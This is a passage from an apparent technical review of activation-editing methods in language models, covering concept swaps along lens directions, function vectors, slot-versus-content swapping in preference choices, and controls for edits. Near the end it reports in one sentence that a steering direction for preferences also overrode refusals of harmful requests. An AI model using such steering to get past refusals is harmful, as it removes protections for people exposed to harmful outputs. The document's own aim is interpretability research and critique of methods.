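Like the token edit, the swap subtracts one direction and adds another, but its strength depends on how much of each direction the hidden state already contains. If the state contains little of s, c_s and c_t may be nearly equal, in which case the swap barely changes the state.

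The experiments used Anthropic's Claude models and often targeted concepts that did not appear in the text. In one prompt, the model had to give "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs". Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the hidden states changed the answer from 8 to 6. A larger test used 50 questions of this type and replaced each concept with a random one from the same category. The new correct answer became the most likely one in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

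Another test applied the same swap to questions that asked for different facts about the same thing, such as the capital, language and continent of a country. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised this to 101. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present, as the formula predicts. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words.

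One experiment compared lens directions with vectors built from averages. The researchers asked the model to talk about a concept, recorded the hidden state just before its reply, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a combination of 16 lens directions, which accounted for only 6 to 7% of its variance, and a remainder. With both parts scaled to the same length, swapping along the lens part put the intended answer in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Swapping along the original lens directions did so in 88%. Most of an averaged vector can therefore be irrelevant to whether the model names the concept, even if the vector describes the hidden states well.

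The remainder may still matter for other behavior. In passages written in Spanish, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the hidden states changed the model's answer when the question asked for the language or for a famous author who wrote in it. When the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so information about the language must also exist in a form that the swap does not change.

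Independent results are mixed. A replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B reproduced several of the main findings, using only 25 short texts to estimate J_ℓ. But in some of its prompts, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, which makes it harder to tell which of the two the edit changed. On GPT-2 small and medium, the logit lens identified the model's next token better than the Jacobian lens at 33 of 34 layers. It also better predicted the tokens that followed in the text, a task the Jacobian lens should be good at. The Jacobian lens is evidently not an improvement for every model and purpose, although the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and predicting upcoming words is different from finding unspoken concepts.

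Critics also expect errors in the lens directions to do more harm in editing than in reading, because an edit adds the error to the hidden state. The method is limited to concepts that correspond to single tokens.

### Function vectors on word tasks

Shih and colleagues asked whether function vectors, the summed average outputs of selected attention heads, work by restoring the hidden state the model would normally have during the task. They studied two cases in which steering worked well: putting verbs into the past tense with a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish with a Llama model. They started from a prompt whose examples had shuffled answers and used the same prompt with correct answers for comparison.

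The next table shows how much each change to the last token's hidden state favored the target answer over an alternative. A value of 1 is the effect of copying in the hidden states from the correct prompt at the chosen layer (layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama) and all later ones. All other changes are made only at the chosen layer.

| Change | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the hidden state from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
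| Add the function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add the function vector at natural strength | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add one of three other task-related directions, equally long | 0.612 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |
| Add a random direction, equally long | 0.175 | within the same range |

"Natural strength" is the distance between the hidden states of the shuffled and correct prompts. The full function vectors were 77 times the typical distance in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Steering therefore did not work by restoring the natural hidden state at that layer.

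Copying the hidden state failed here, although Hendel and colleagues made models perform tasks by overwriting a single hidden state. Differences in setup may explain this. They overwrote a middle layer in a prompt that contained no examples. Here, later layers could still attend to the shuffled examples, and the last token may not yet have collected much information about the task by layer 7 or 8.

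The factors of 77 and 26 also do not compare a function vector with a task effect, because the shuffled translation prompt contains the same English and Spanish words as the correct one. Any information about the task in these words cancels out in the difference. The average hidden states of two different tasks could be much farther apart.

In Llama, only the vector for the right task had a large effect. In Qwen, the vector for a different task worked at least as well as the right one, so much of the effect was not specific to the task. Shih and colleagues also subtracted the vector a few layers after adding it, which eliminated the task-specific effect. If the vector had started a process within those few layers that could continue without it, subtracting it should have made little difference.

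They also tried a function vector on the state-tracking task. It produced the intended next state in 64% of new examples, not far below the rate for the edit based on averages. Only 6 to 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the subspace that the other edit used, so two edits can lead to similar answers through very different changes to the hidden state.

### Swapping an option's slot and content

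In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time, such as a math problem and a request for a story, and let it choose which to complete. "Task" here means an option offered to the model, not a function it infers from examples. They swapped hidden states to test whether the state at the end of the user's message stores the preferred option's slot, its content or both.

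They ran each pair in both orders and copied the hidden state at the end-of-message token from one run into the other. Copying it at all layers reversed the model's choice in 57% of 9,611 cases. Copying it at a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, reversed more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34, and had almost no effect again at layer 35. The model had apparently finished using the stored choice by then.

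In a follow-up with 200 cases, copying between the two orders reversed 84% of choices. The rate fell to 31% when the receiving prompt contained two unrelated options, but only to 75% when the labels changed from "A" and "B" to "1" and "2". Gilg and colleagues attribute the 31% to the slot and the other 53 percentage points to the content, and argue that the two signals agree when the preferred option is still available.

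This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the reversed order. If the model chose the math problem when it was in the second slot, the math problem is in the first slot of the receiving prompt, so a signal for the slot and a signal for the content would favor different options. The drop to 31% may also have a simpler cause. With unrelated options, the model's own choice will often already be in the slot that the copied state favors, so there is no choice to reverse. Recording the slot and the content of every choice, and treating them as crossed factors, would separate the two signals more reliably.

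### Controls for an edit

A common control is a random direction of the same length. Gilg and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the model's preferences, then added its direction to the tokens of one option and subtracted it from those of the other. In Gemma, the probability of choosing the first option ranged from about 1% to 99% depending on the sign, while random directions had no effect. Random directions are an easy test because, in thousands of dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular to almost everything the model uses. In Shih and colleagues' Qwen experiment, the function vector clearly beat a random direction but not the vector for another task. Directions for other tasks, or correct vectors with swapped labels, are more informative controls. Reporting the edit's length relative to natural differences between hidden states also helps.

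Estimating the vectors, choosing the layer and strength, and measuring the result each require a separate set of texts. Shih and colleagues followed this procedure, with 64 new prompts for each model. Gilg and colleagues chose the range of strengths to display after seeing the evaluation results, and 38 of their 150 test pairs contained an option already used for calibration. This probably matters little for an effect as large as theirs, but it could produce a small apparent effect.

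A test of token edits should use both new texts and a task that played no part in estimating the token effects. Otherwise, the estimates include part of the interaction that the test is supposed to detect. In the two-task example, the difference between tokens b and a in task 2 alone is (1, −4). Applying it to task 1 with token a gives (4.5, 0), which is 2 away from the true cell mean, compared with 1 when both tasks are used for the estimate. In general, leaving out the tested task multiplies the error by K/(K − 1) for K tasks, which doubles it for two tasks and raises it by about 9% for twelve.

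Finally, an edit needs a test on output it should not affect, such as the model's predictions on ordinary text. Gilg and colleagues found that their preference direction also overrode refusals of harmful requests. In one of their open-ended tests, the text became much less coherent when the added vector was longer than about 5% of a hidden state's typical length.

Accurate readings can't replace any of these tests. The probe's predictions correlated with measured preferences at 0.946 in Qwen-3.5-122B and 0.874 in Gemma. Yet in a small test with ten pairs of options, steering along the probe's direction changed the probability of a choice by only 6 percentage points in Qwen, compared with 94 in Gemma. Even in Gemma, removing the direction from every hidden state at a given layer left 98 to 99% of choices unchanged. Adding a direction can therefore strongly affect the model's choices even if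 those choices don't depend on it.
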